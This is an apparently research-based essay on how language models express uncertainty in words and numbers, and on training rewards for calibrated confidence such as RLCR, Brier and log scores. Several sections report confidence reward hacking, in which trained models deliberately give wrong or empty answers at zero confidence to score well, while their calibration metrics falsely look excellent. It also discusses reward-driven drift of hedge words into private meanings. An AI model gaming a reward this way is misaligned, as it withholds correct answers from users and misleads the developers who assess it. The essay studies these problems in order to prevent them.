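If a language model translates the words into probabilities, it matters whether it understands them as people do. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 94 people, ten models and 14 expressions. Each item reported someone's opinion, for example that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets. Each person or model then said how probable Maria thinks it is, in steps of five percentage points. Nobody could know anything about Maria's boss, so the answers reflected only the word.

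The main measure was the chance that an answer matches a randomly chosen person's answer for the same word. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, because they disagree with one another. GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%, while two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1% and 8.1%. Seven of the ten models were significantly closer to the popular answers than a typical person.

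Tang and colleagues had reached a less favorable conclusion about GPT-4, whose estimates differed significantly from those of the 123 survey participants on 12 of 17 expressions. Its median was off by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for both "probable" and "unlikely". The two findings are compatible because a model can differ significantly from the human average and still be closer to it than most people are. In Belem and colleagues' data, an individual's average reading of a word was about 9 points from the population's, while GPT-4's was under 5 points away.

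More worryingly, when the models could check a statement against their own knowledge, its truth affected their answers. Belem and colleagues wrote 60 such statements from easy trivia questions, some true and some false, and again asked only what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. But across the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and for "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. On 400 more statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

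The bias also affects what models write. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. For the passage on human causes of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the passage linking vaccination to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline understates what "probable" conveyed in the passage, though many editors would welcome its caution.

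Petridis and colleagues tested the words without any statement attached. They asked 19 models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. They then compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and matched the human averages almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the others somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was again for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

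The models also came closer than people to giving "likely" and "unlikely" probabilities that add up to 100%. The models' averages add up to about 96%, and the human averages to only 85%. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation with each number, each model's answers generally became more consistent, but the differences between models grew. A few models gave badly wrong values. For example, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave "almost certain" a value of 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt.

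If models choose words on the same scale, the upward shift can mislead readers. Suppose a model's estimate is 25% when it calls a side effect "unlikely", and a patient takes the word to mean 18%. The patient is then more reassured than the estimate justifies, even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated.

### A table, a trained mapper or a reader

The simplest method is a fixed table that matches each phrase to a probability. In their biography test, Band and colleagues gave Claude 2 a table of ten phrases, from "almost impossible" at 5% to "almost certain" at 95%, with "good chance" at 65%. Claude assigned values to phrases not in the table by analogy.

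Claude often had to extend the list of ten phrases. The biographies printed in the paper are full of "I believe", "I am confident", "I am certain" and "I am uncertain whether", none of which is on the list. So the calibration error for biographies depends partly on Claude's guesses about what such phrases mean. Duan and colleagues' larger table of 115 phrases has entries for the main words (67% for "believe", 90% for "confident", 96% for "certain" and 36% for "uncertain"), but not for "if memory serves" or "I'm under the impression".

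A model can be trained to turn whole sentences into probabilities. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four large models answer 200 questions with varying degrees of confidence. They sampled 10,000 sentences from the answers and paid five people to rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. They then trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to predict a rating from the sentence.

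On held-out sentences, the mapper had a mean squared error of 50.7, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, when asked for a number, had a mean squared error of 183.2, or a typical error of about 13.5 points. The mapper processed a benchmark in 1.3 seconds that took GPT-5 about 11 minutes, which matters if a training run has to score hundreds of thousands of answers.

The figure of 7 points makes the mapper look better than it is, because Tao and colleagues first removed most of the disagreement from the ratings. For each intended level of confidence, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that level's average, which left 12,762 of 50,000. The test set then used the average rating for each sentence that had at least three ratings left. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others must have been honest minority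 readings. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple", and that a distribution might represent such a sentence better than an average.

The remaining option is to have a reader model interpret the words during training, as Band and colleagues did when they rewarded the model based on a learned reader's forecasts. This reader uses the surrounding paragraph, so it can, in principle, interpret "possible" differently for deafness and insomnia. It can also weigh two hedges on the same point, such as the tanager paragraph's conflicting statements about color. A table of words and their probabilities has no rule for combining hedges, although Duan and colleagues average the phrases in an answer, citing evidence that people do roughly the same.

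How accurately a reader turns words such as "likely" into probabilities depends on the model used. Petridis and colleagues tested whether models use these words consistently by giving each model a number, asking for a word that fits it, and then asking separately what number the word stands for. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. Llama3-8B's differed by 27.7 points, more than the 25-point average error from answering 50 every time. Small models are the natural choice for scoring every answer in a training run, but they would first need training on how people interpret these words.

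Band and colleagues' experiment turns phrases into probabilities in more than one way. The learned reader imitated forecasts that Claude had made without the list of ten phrases, while the biography test used the list. If the two assign different probabilities to "I am confident", the model is trained to use the phrase with one meaning but scored as if it had another. This mismatch could account for part of the remaining calibration error on biographies, though it is impossible to tell from the paper how much.

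### What vagueness costs

All these translations usually end in a single number per phrase, and the single number conceals a cost that real readers bear. Suppose that different readers take the same word to mean different probabilities r, with mean m and variance v. For a claim with outcome y, split each reader's error into two parts:

r − y = (r − m) + (m − y)

Now square both sides and average over readers. The first part contributes v and the second contributes (m − y)². The cross term, 2(r − m)(m − y), averages to zero because the readings are as far above m as below it in total. So

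average of (r − y)² = (m − y)² + v

The average squared error across readers equals the squared error of their mean reading plus the variance of their readings, v. If readings of "likely" have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.12, then v = 0.0144. Assuming for now that everyone reads "70%" as 0.70, the average squared error for "likely" is 0.0144 higher than for "70%".

| Wording and scoring | Loss if true | Loss if false | Average loss, p = 0.7 |
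| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "70%" | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| "Likely", scored from a table as 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| "Likely", scored separately for each reader | 0.104 | 0.504 | 0.224 |

Vagueness adds a penalty of 0.0144 whether the claim is true or false. Stating a probability 12 points away from the true one adds the same amount to the expected Brier penalty. The fixed table in the second row omits this penalty, so training with it does not reward a model for writing "70%" instead of "likely".

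A standard deviation of 0.12 may be too low. If the answers in the 1982 study followed a bell curve, a middle half running from 55% to 85% would imply a standard deviation of about 0.22 and a penalty of about 0.05. For "possible", suppose half the readers say 5% and the other half say 50%. The penalty is again about 0.05, more than half the penalty for stating 60% for a claim that deserves 90%. The log score also penalizes vagueness. For "likely" with the original figures, its average penalty is about 0.034, roughly the same as for a 12-point misstatement.

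For the reward to include this penalty, it has to average the readers' scores, not their readings. If a panel of models has its readings averaged to 70% before scoring, it behaves like the table. Scoring each member of the same panel separately and then averaging the scores produces the third row of the table. A single learned reader gives one forecast for each text, so its score also leaves out the penalty. The ratings that Tao and colleagues discarded would have been useful here because they contain information about the spread.

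Percentages aren't exact either. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and hear "65%" as an approximation, and that readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misinterpret them. The variance in interpretation is probably still much smaller than for words. They also report that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners tend to prefer numbers, which fits the arithmetic, since this variance hurts the listener.

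The derivation assumes that readings don't depend on whether the claim is true, but Belem and colleagues' results show that a model's readings do. This can turn the penalty for a vague word into an advantage. For example, a reader model that knows the answers might take "possible" as 75% when the claim is true and 25% when it is false, a gap about as large as the one they found for that word. Its squared error would be 0.0625 either way. If the writer honestly put "50%" and the model copied the number, the error would be 0.25. The vaguer wording scores better because the model uses its own knowledge to interpret it, which a human reader who doesn't know the answer can't do. Instructing the model to ignore what it knows may not be enough, since the models in this experiment were told to report the speaker's belief and not their own.

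### How a word could acquire a private meaning

If a writer and a reader train together and are both rewarded according to the Brier score of the reader's forecast, the reward doesn't require them to use words in their ordinary sense. If the writer uses "likely" for claims that are true 30% of the time, and the reader learns to forecast 30% whenever it sees "likely", the pair gets the same reward as a pair that uses the word normally. Calibration measured with this reader would look perfect, but a person who takes "likely" to mean 70% would have a Brier score that is worse by (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 per claim on average.

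Fitting the translation to the facts has a similar effect. Duan and colleagues did this deliberately with VOCAL. They prompted models to answer questions using phrases from a list, then used the log score to fit a value for each phrase so that the average value in an answer predicted whether the answer was right. Because some phrases were rare, an extra term kept the values of similarly spelled phrases close together. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted values were very different from human ones.

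| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "sure" | 84% | 83% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "likely" | 0% | 66% |

These fitted values are hard to read as literal frequencies. The lowest is exactly 0 and the highest ("absolutely certain") is exactly 1, which suggests some rescaling, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all share one value. The order is still odd enough to matter, since GPT-4o's "I think" got a far higher value than its "very likely". A fitted table is a sensible tool for software that filters out doubtful answers. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, it raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 with human values, which is worse than chance, to about 0.6. Using the table as a reward would be a mistake, because refitting it during training would let the meanings of the model's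 phrases drift without penalty.

GPT-4o wasn't trained against this table, so its odd usage isn't an example of a reward producing a private code. So far, the danger is mostly inferred from the form of the reward. But there is some evidence that models learn new codes easily. When Eikema and colleagues replaced all nine of their phrases with others (such as "maybe" for "possible" and "good chance" for "quite likely") and adjusted the evaluation to match, the trained model expressed its confidence as consistently as before.

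Freezing the reader before the writer starts training prevents the two from shifting a word's meaning together, which is the most direct way for meanings to drift. Band and colleagues froze the reader and also penalized the writer for drifting from its starting model, which discourages unusual wording. A frozen reader can still misread some phrases, and the writer will adapt to its misreadings. Consistency checks won't reveal this problem. Petridis and colleagues' check converts a number to a word and back, so a model that calls 90% "unlikely" and then reads "unlikely" as 90% gets a perfect score.

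A comparison with people who have had no contact with the training does reveal this drift. Designers could ask such people what probabilities the model's most common phrases convey, repeat this as its style changes, and compute calibration from the answers. Band and colleagues' human test was a step in this direction, but it mostly covered percentages. It would also help if the model used a short list of hedges with standardized meanings, as some professions already do, and showed the definitions to the reader. Writing "likely (about 70%)" goes further, since it leaves very little room for the word's meaning to drift and removes most of the variance.

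### Faithful words and accurate words

Even when everyone reads a word as 70%, we can separately check whether that figure matches the model's internal confidence (which Eikema and colleagues call faithfulness) and whether about 70% of such claims are true (calibration).

To measure faithfulness, they ask the model the same question many times. The confidence C in a claim is the share of the sampled answers that don't contradict it. The decisiveness D is the probability that the wording conveys, which GPT-5 estimates using the bands described earlier. The faithfulness of an answer is

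1 − average of |D − C| over its claims

The absolute gap between D and C is safe to use here because C is a frequency rather than a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the gap is smallest when D equals C. To get an overall score, Eikema and colleagues group answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. With this weighting, a model that sounds certain about everything scores about 0.5, however often its confidence is actually high.

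Three open models had faithfulness scores of 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA questions when they answered normally, and only 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues then had each model answer each of thousands of questions ten times, inserted the hedge that matched each answer's consistency, and trained the model to reproduce the hedged answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. In a third of its answers, the trained model gave a name and described it in the same sentence as "impossible", the hedge assigned to a consistency of 10% or less.

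This training requires only the model's own answers, not facts, so it can't correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1949 as the novelist's birth year in nine answers out of ten because a popular website has the wrong date. "Very likely 1949" is then faithful, but if only half of the claims the model repeats this consistently are true, a calibrated model would say "about 50%".

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose hedges that reflected the agreement among ten of its own answers, but such agreement can be a poor estimate of accuracy. On SimpleQA, this agreement had an ECE of 0.486 when treated as a probability, so a model that conveyed it perfectly would still have been badly overconfident or underconfident on many questions. The trained model's wording had an even higher ECE of 0.755, only slightly below the 0.778 before training. On the easier questions of NQ-Open, the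 same training reduced the ECE from 0.440 to 0.284.

A proper scoring rule applied to a checker's labels rewards calibration, regardless of how consistent the model's repeated answers are. If a model gives 1949 nine times out of ten but such answers are right only about half the time, it scores best on average by writing "about 50%", which is accurate but unfaithful by Eikema and colleagues' measure. They object that training on correctness needs outside labels and may overwrite the model's original beliefs. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for someone who has to act on the answer, because the decision depends on whether the claim is true, not on how strongly the model believes it. The case for faithfulness is stronger where labels are missing, as with the many claims that a search can neither support nor contradict.

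Repeated answers may also not reveal what a model believes. Someone who thinks 1949 is 60% likely and 1951 is 40% likely could reasonably answer "1949" every time they are asked for a single year. "About 60%" would then be a more honest report of their confidence than "100%", but the measure would count it as a 40-point gap because the answers were completely consistent. Band and colleagues trained their model in two stages, first using summaries to aim for faithfulness and then using the log score to aim for calibration.

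## Paying for correctness and confidence together

A proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score on a given answer when it reports its true confidence, but in reinforcement learning the model also chooses the answer. Suppose someone asks where the imaginary novelist died, and the model thinks Lisbon is 60% likely. Under the Brier score, "Lisbon" at 60% scores −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer, such as "On the moon" at 0%, scores 0 every time, which is the highest possible score. The log score also has a maximum of 0, and the model can reach it the same way. The model's best answer can match that expected score only if the model is certain the answer is correct.

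Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The model answers wrongly, or declines in a way that the grader counts as wrong, because low confidence in a wrong answer scores well. It needs no knowledge to do so, since almost any string of text is a wrong answer. (In a long answer, the same incentive also affects which claims the model makes.)

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its Brier loss and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. They note that a penalty for drifting from the starting model might slow the collapse, but the incentive to answer badly would remain.

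### A point for being right

Their remedy, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, is to add 1 point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

y − (c − y)²

The combined score uses the formula derived earlier by averaging over abstention thresholds. A right answer stated with confidence c scores 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one scores −c². If c equals the model's actual probability p of being right, the average score is p − p(1 − p), which is p². "Lisbon" at 60% now scores 0.36 on average, while "on the moon" at 0% still scores 0.

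Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when c equals p. They also prove that, among answers stated with c equal to p, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, if the model assigns "Porto" a 30% chance of being right, answering "Porto" with 30% confidence has an expected reward of only 0.09, so the more likely answer, "Lisbon", is the better choice.

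The proof also shows how large the payment for correctness has to be. Let the reward be λy + S(c, y), where S is a proper score and λ is the payment. The payment doesn't depend on c, so honesty remains the best policy. An honest model averages λp + G(p), where G is the curve of honest average scores from the section on scoring rules. The slope of that average is

λ + G′(p) = λ + S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)

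The average therefore never falls as p rises, as long as λ is at least S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) for every p. That difference is how many more points the scoring rule gives a wrong answer than a right one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, it is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so the smallest value of λ that works is 1 point.

Under the log score, a wrong answer given with confidence p scores ln((1 − p)/p) more than a correct one, and this difference grows without limit as p approaches 0. No fixed reward for correctness can offset it for every question, which is why Damani and colleagues require a bounded rule. Setting a minimum confidence limits the difference, so if the model can't state a confidence below about 0.5%, a reward of 5.3 points is enough.

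### The log score in practice

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to see whether a model would exploit the log score. A hidden random process repeatedly picks one of five options, and the model sees up to five earlier picks and predicts the next. It can also answer −1, which is never right, with 0% confidence. A model trained with the log score plus 1 point for correctness answered −1 almost every time and had zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score plus 1 point for correctness kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

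On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and its ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.03. The paper concludes that hacking may not appear on many datasets even when the reward allows it. But the questions in this test came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them. A model that gives up selectively would do so mainly on questions it is likely to get wrong, and there were relatively few of those here.

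*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026), from the same conference, uses a clipped log score and treats accuracy as secondary. Even with clipping, a model can earn close to the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrong and stating the lowest confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, the paper showed that training can preserve accuracy by applying the reward only to the text where the model assesses and states its confidence. The answer then gets no training signal, so the model can't learn from the reward to answer wrong on purpose.

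### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. The model gave an answer, analyzed what might be wrong with that answer, and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares RLCR with several alternatives, on HotpotQA and on average over six datasets not used in training. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

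| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| Correctness only, then Brier score on the confidence text | 62.0%, 0.08, 0.53 | 52.8%, 0.25, 0.57 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

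The model trained only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence for nearly everything, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate. RLCR removed almost all of that calibration error and lost less than one point of accuracy. Discrimination improved less than calibration did. Stating 62.1% for every HotpotQA answer would give a Brier loss of about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21.

The six other datasets cover trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. RLCR's calibration error on these datasets was less than half that of correctness-only training, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question. The confidence in the different answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets, which can't be right if only one answer is correct.

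The written analysis contributes to the improvement, but less than the reward does. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Giving the correctness-only model the instructions for writing an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results on mathematics were similar. With 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for correctness-only training. A short round of supervised training beforehand, meant to make the analyses more specific, raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. It also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

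### A general test for reward schemes

Tan and colleagues ask which reward schemes are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme is safe from confidence reward hacking if it meets two conditions:

- Honest confidence is the best report for every p.
- The average reward of an honest model rises with p.

(Their definition also requires f to rise and g to fall as c rises, but they show that this follows from the condition on honesty.)

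Their theorem turns these conditions into something a designer can check. The slopes of f and g must satisfy

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c

and this shared value must never be positive. That makes honesty optimal. The remaining requirement is that f is at least as large as g when confidence is close to zero. The slope of the honest average is f(p) − g(p), and since f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero. If a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so everywhere.

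For a Brier score with weight k and 1 point for correctness, f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². At zero confidence, f is 1 − k and g is 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. Honestly reporting the probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. The next table gives this average for several schemes. A deliberate mistake at 0% confidence earns 0 under all of them.

| True probability (p) | Brier alone | 1 point plus Brier, k = 1 | 1 point plus Brier, k = 2 | 1 point plus log score |
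| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With k = 2, a model that has a 30% chance of being right scores −0.12 on average by trying and 0 by giving up. Trying scores better on average only if the chance is above 50%. With the log score, the chance has to be above about 65%.

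A model could also give up only part of the time. If it has a 60% chance of being right when it tries, it can write gibberish in half of its answers and honestly state 30% confidence for all of them. This never beats both always trying and always giving up, because the curve of honest averages is convex. The best policy for any question is therefore one of those two. So a scheme that fails the test can leave a model's behavior on easy questions unchanged while teaching it to give up on hard ones.

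The schemes that pass are those built from abstention thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme is a non-negatively weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' threshold scores, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. The intuition is that at each threshold, an honest model answers only when its expected gain is positive, and a higher chance of being right raises that gain and makes it positive at more thresholds.

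A designer sometimes wants the model to give up, for example if speculation could spread falsehoods. Tan and colleagues suggest building a scheme that fails the test below a chosen confidence, but this sets the confidence at which the average score for honest answers stops falling and starts to rise. With a Brier weight k of 2, that point is 25%, but giving up remains the better policy until p reaches 50%. For any k above 1, the cut-off for giving up is 1 − 1/k, so a designer who wants the model to decline below 20% would set k to 1.25.

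### What happened when models could cheat

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller open model, with each kind of reward. Their main test was a version of HotpotQA with the same kind of missing paragraphs. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | All evidence present | Half missing | All missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
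| 1 point plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 point plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The two scores reduced accuracy when used alone, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment. With k = 2, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers on the easiest questions and 54% fewer on the hardest than it did with correctness-only training. With the log score, it gave 68% and 90% fewer. The relative losses were larger on the hardest questions, but in percentage points the log score lost the most on the easiest questions, where accuracy had been highest. By the end of training, a model hacking the score might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The safe scheme, k = 1, kept accuracy within a percentage point of correctness-only training at every difficulty level.

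This kind of hacking is easy to miss. With k = 2, the model's overall accuracy was 28.6%, slightly above the 27.9% it had before reinforcement learning. A developer who saw only those two figures would conclude that training had done little harm, though the same model could have reached 42.0%. Its calibration would also look excellent, because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers can easily assign them low confidence. Its ECE was lower than that of the model trained with k = 1 (0.041 against 0.064), and its AUROC was much higher (0.89 against 0.75).

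The theory is worse at predicting when hacking will occur. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, correctness-only training reached 42% accuracy, but accuracy fell to practically zero with both the log score and k = 2. On the hardest third of Big-Math, correctness-only training and training with k = 2 both reached 32%. Either average can include many questions that the model nearly always gets right, so that possibility does not by itself explain the difference. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

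The log score no longer harmed accuracy once its weight was reduced. Models could state confidence in whole-number percentages, and 0 was mapped to about 0.5%, so a confidence of exactly zero was impossible. With the log score at 0.19 (1/5.3) times its usual weight, a reward of 1 point for correctness was enough to keep accuracy on the modified HotpotQA at 41.9%, against 42.0% for correctness-only training.

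A model trained with a reward that passes the test may still attempt fewer questions than one trained only for correctness. Qwen 3 4B, trained on the same questions with k = 1, got 18.9% right when all the evidence was missing, compared with 21.3% for correctness-only training. A judge model found that it declined to answer 25% of those questions, against 6% after correctness-only training. It had declined 27% of them before training, so RLCR barely reduced an existing tendency. This is probably because the average reward under honest confidence is p², which rises very little when p is close to zero. An attempt with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average under a plain correctness reward but only 0.01 under RLCR. Halving the Brier weight would raise that to 0.055.

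The Brier–log hybrid also passes the test, but accuracy drops more with it. When a model reports its confidence honestly and its probability p of being correct is near zero, the hybrid's expected reward is about p²/2, half of RLCR's. On DeepMath-103K, the smaller Qwen model reached 26% accuracy with the hybrid, compared with 41% with RLCR's reward and 42% with a reward for correctness alone. The smaller reward on hard questions would explain the gap, but unstable training could also have caused it.

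### Schemes that lean one way

Safe schemes can penalize overstated and understated confidence differently. The Brier–log hybrid penalizes overstating a 60% chance by 20 percentage points about twice as heavily as understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues also constructed a family of schemes, called Overconfidence-k, that penalize understatement more. With their setting of k = 4, stating 80% instead of 60% lowers the score by 0.020 points on average, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.028.

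Proper scoring rules can penalize overstatement and understatement differently because they weight decision thresholds differently. A misstatement causes wrong decisions only at thresholds between the stated and the true probability, so extra weight on low thresholds penalizes understatement more, and extra weight on high thresholds penalizes overstatement more. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes overstatement and understatement of the same size equally.

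The best report is still p. A model that considers a 50% and a 70% chance of being correct equally likely should report 60%, because the expected reward for any given report is linear in p. Unequal penalties for overstating and understating confidence matter when a model can't control its stated confidence precisely. If its reports scatter around their target, it does better by aiming slightly towards the side where errors lose less reward. Training that stops before reaching the best policy may leave a similar bias.

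In the experiments, schemes that favored overconfidence or underconfidence generally moved models in that direction. On Big-Math, the small Qwen model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 points after correctness-only training, 18 with an extreme overconfident scheme, 4 with k = 4, and 2 with RLCR's reward. With one of the underconfident schemes, its confidence was 4 points below its accuracy. The pattern was less regular on the modified HotpotQA, where every scheme left the model overconfident, including those meant to make it underconfident. A designer who wants a cautious model, perhaps for medical use, can choose a scheme that favors underconfidence, but the scheme may not produce one.

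### Training confidence separately

The alternative to rewarding correctness and confidence together is to keep the confidence reward from affecting the answer, which closes the loophole. Damani and colleagues tested two versions, both of which appear in the table of RLCR's results. In one, they trained the model for correctness and then applied the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence that follow the answer. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a second model of the same size to predict whether its answers were right. The preference pairs in *Think Through Uncertainty* also close the loophole, since both answers in a pair contain the same claims.

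Scoring only the confidence text kept accuracy at 62.0% and lowered the ECE to 0.08. But the AUROC was 0.53, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest two explanations. After correctness training, a model may be less able to learn from a new reward, or learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

The second model did better and sometimes beat joint training. On Big-Math and similar problems, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* with their own mathematics-trained models and found the same advantage. With Qwen3-8B, a separate estimator had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics, compared with 0.76 for RLCR. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR did better (0.66 against 0.57). A separate model seems to learn what mistakes look like on the training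 questions, while a model that judges its own answers transfers more of that ability to other subjects. Running a separate model alongside the original also roughly doubles the computation needed for training and use.

ConfTuner (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on labeled examples, without reinforcement learning, using a form of the Brier score that applies to a fixed list of confidence values. Ma and colleagues, whose absolute-gap reward came up earlier, also argue for separation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). Tan and colleagues cite them for the point that training on a proper score alone may improve calibration but reduce accuracy.

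The case for training confidence separately is stronger than the RLCR theorem suggests. The theorem shows that correctness and calibration don't conflict at the best possible policy, but real training stops short of that policy, and the model has to learn both tasks from the same reward. In Lee and Lee's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on mathematics with RLCR, compared with 56.9% with correctness-only training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. Damani and colleagues found losses of less than two points for every model they trained with RLCR alone, but a loss of almost nine points on unfamiliar subjects when supervised training came first. The loss appears to depend heavily on the model and the setup. A developer who can't accept any loss of accuracy should train confidence afterwards, and one who expects unfamiliar questions has more reason to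 train both together.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee's own method tries to reduce both the loss of accuracy and the remaining overconfidence. The model states its confidence in the answer, c, and a separate confidence r that its reasoning is sound. The reward is RLCR's, minus a penalty:

If the answer is right: penalty = a(c − r)²

If the answer is wrong: penalty = br²

The designer chooses the weights a and b. The idea is that a model should state high confidence only if it rates both the answer and the reasoning that led to it as likely to be correct.

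The results are better than RLCR's on most measures. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, for models trained on Big-Math.

| Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
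| Llama-8B, other subjects | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

The added penalty makes the reward improper, however. With both weights set to 1, the best report is

c = p / (1 + p − p²)

A model no longer maximizes its average reward by stating its true confidence. With a 50% chance of being right, it does best by stating 40%, and with a 90% chance, it does best by stating about 83%. Deliberate mistakes still lower the reward it can get, because the highest average reward, p²/(1 + p − p²), rises with p, the chance of being right.

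That distortion may account for part of the improvement. Models trained with RLCR tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that lowers every confidence score will bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC hardly changed (from 0.58 to 0.60 on mathematics, and not at all on other subjects), as expected from a general reduction in confidence. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other subjects, which a general reduction can't fully explain.

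The reward's only label is whether the answer is right, so it also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. With both weights at 1, the best value of r is p times c. A model that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument has no incentive to report low confidence in the argument, unless such arguments also tend to produce wrong answers. A simple baseline that subtracts a fixed amount from RLCR's stated confidence would show how much of the improvement in calibration depends on the second number.

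## Choosing which claims to make

A model asked where a novelist died chooses only an answer and a confidence, but a model asked for her biography also chooses which claims to make. It can leave out her birth year, or fill a paragraph with obvious claims, such as that she wrote novels. Proofs that a scoring rule is proper compare different confidences in the same claim, so they don't cover the choice of which claims to make.

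The argument that the choice causes trouble has four premises:

1. For any one claim, a proper score is highest on average when the model states the true probability.
2. That highest average differs between claims. Under the Brier score it is −p(1 − p), and with 1 point added for being right it is p².
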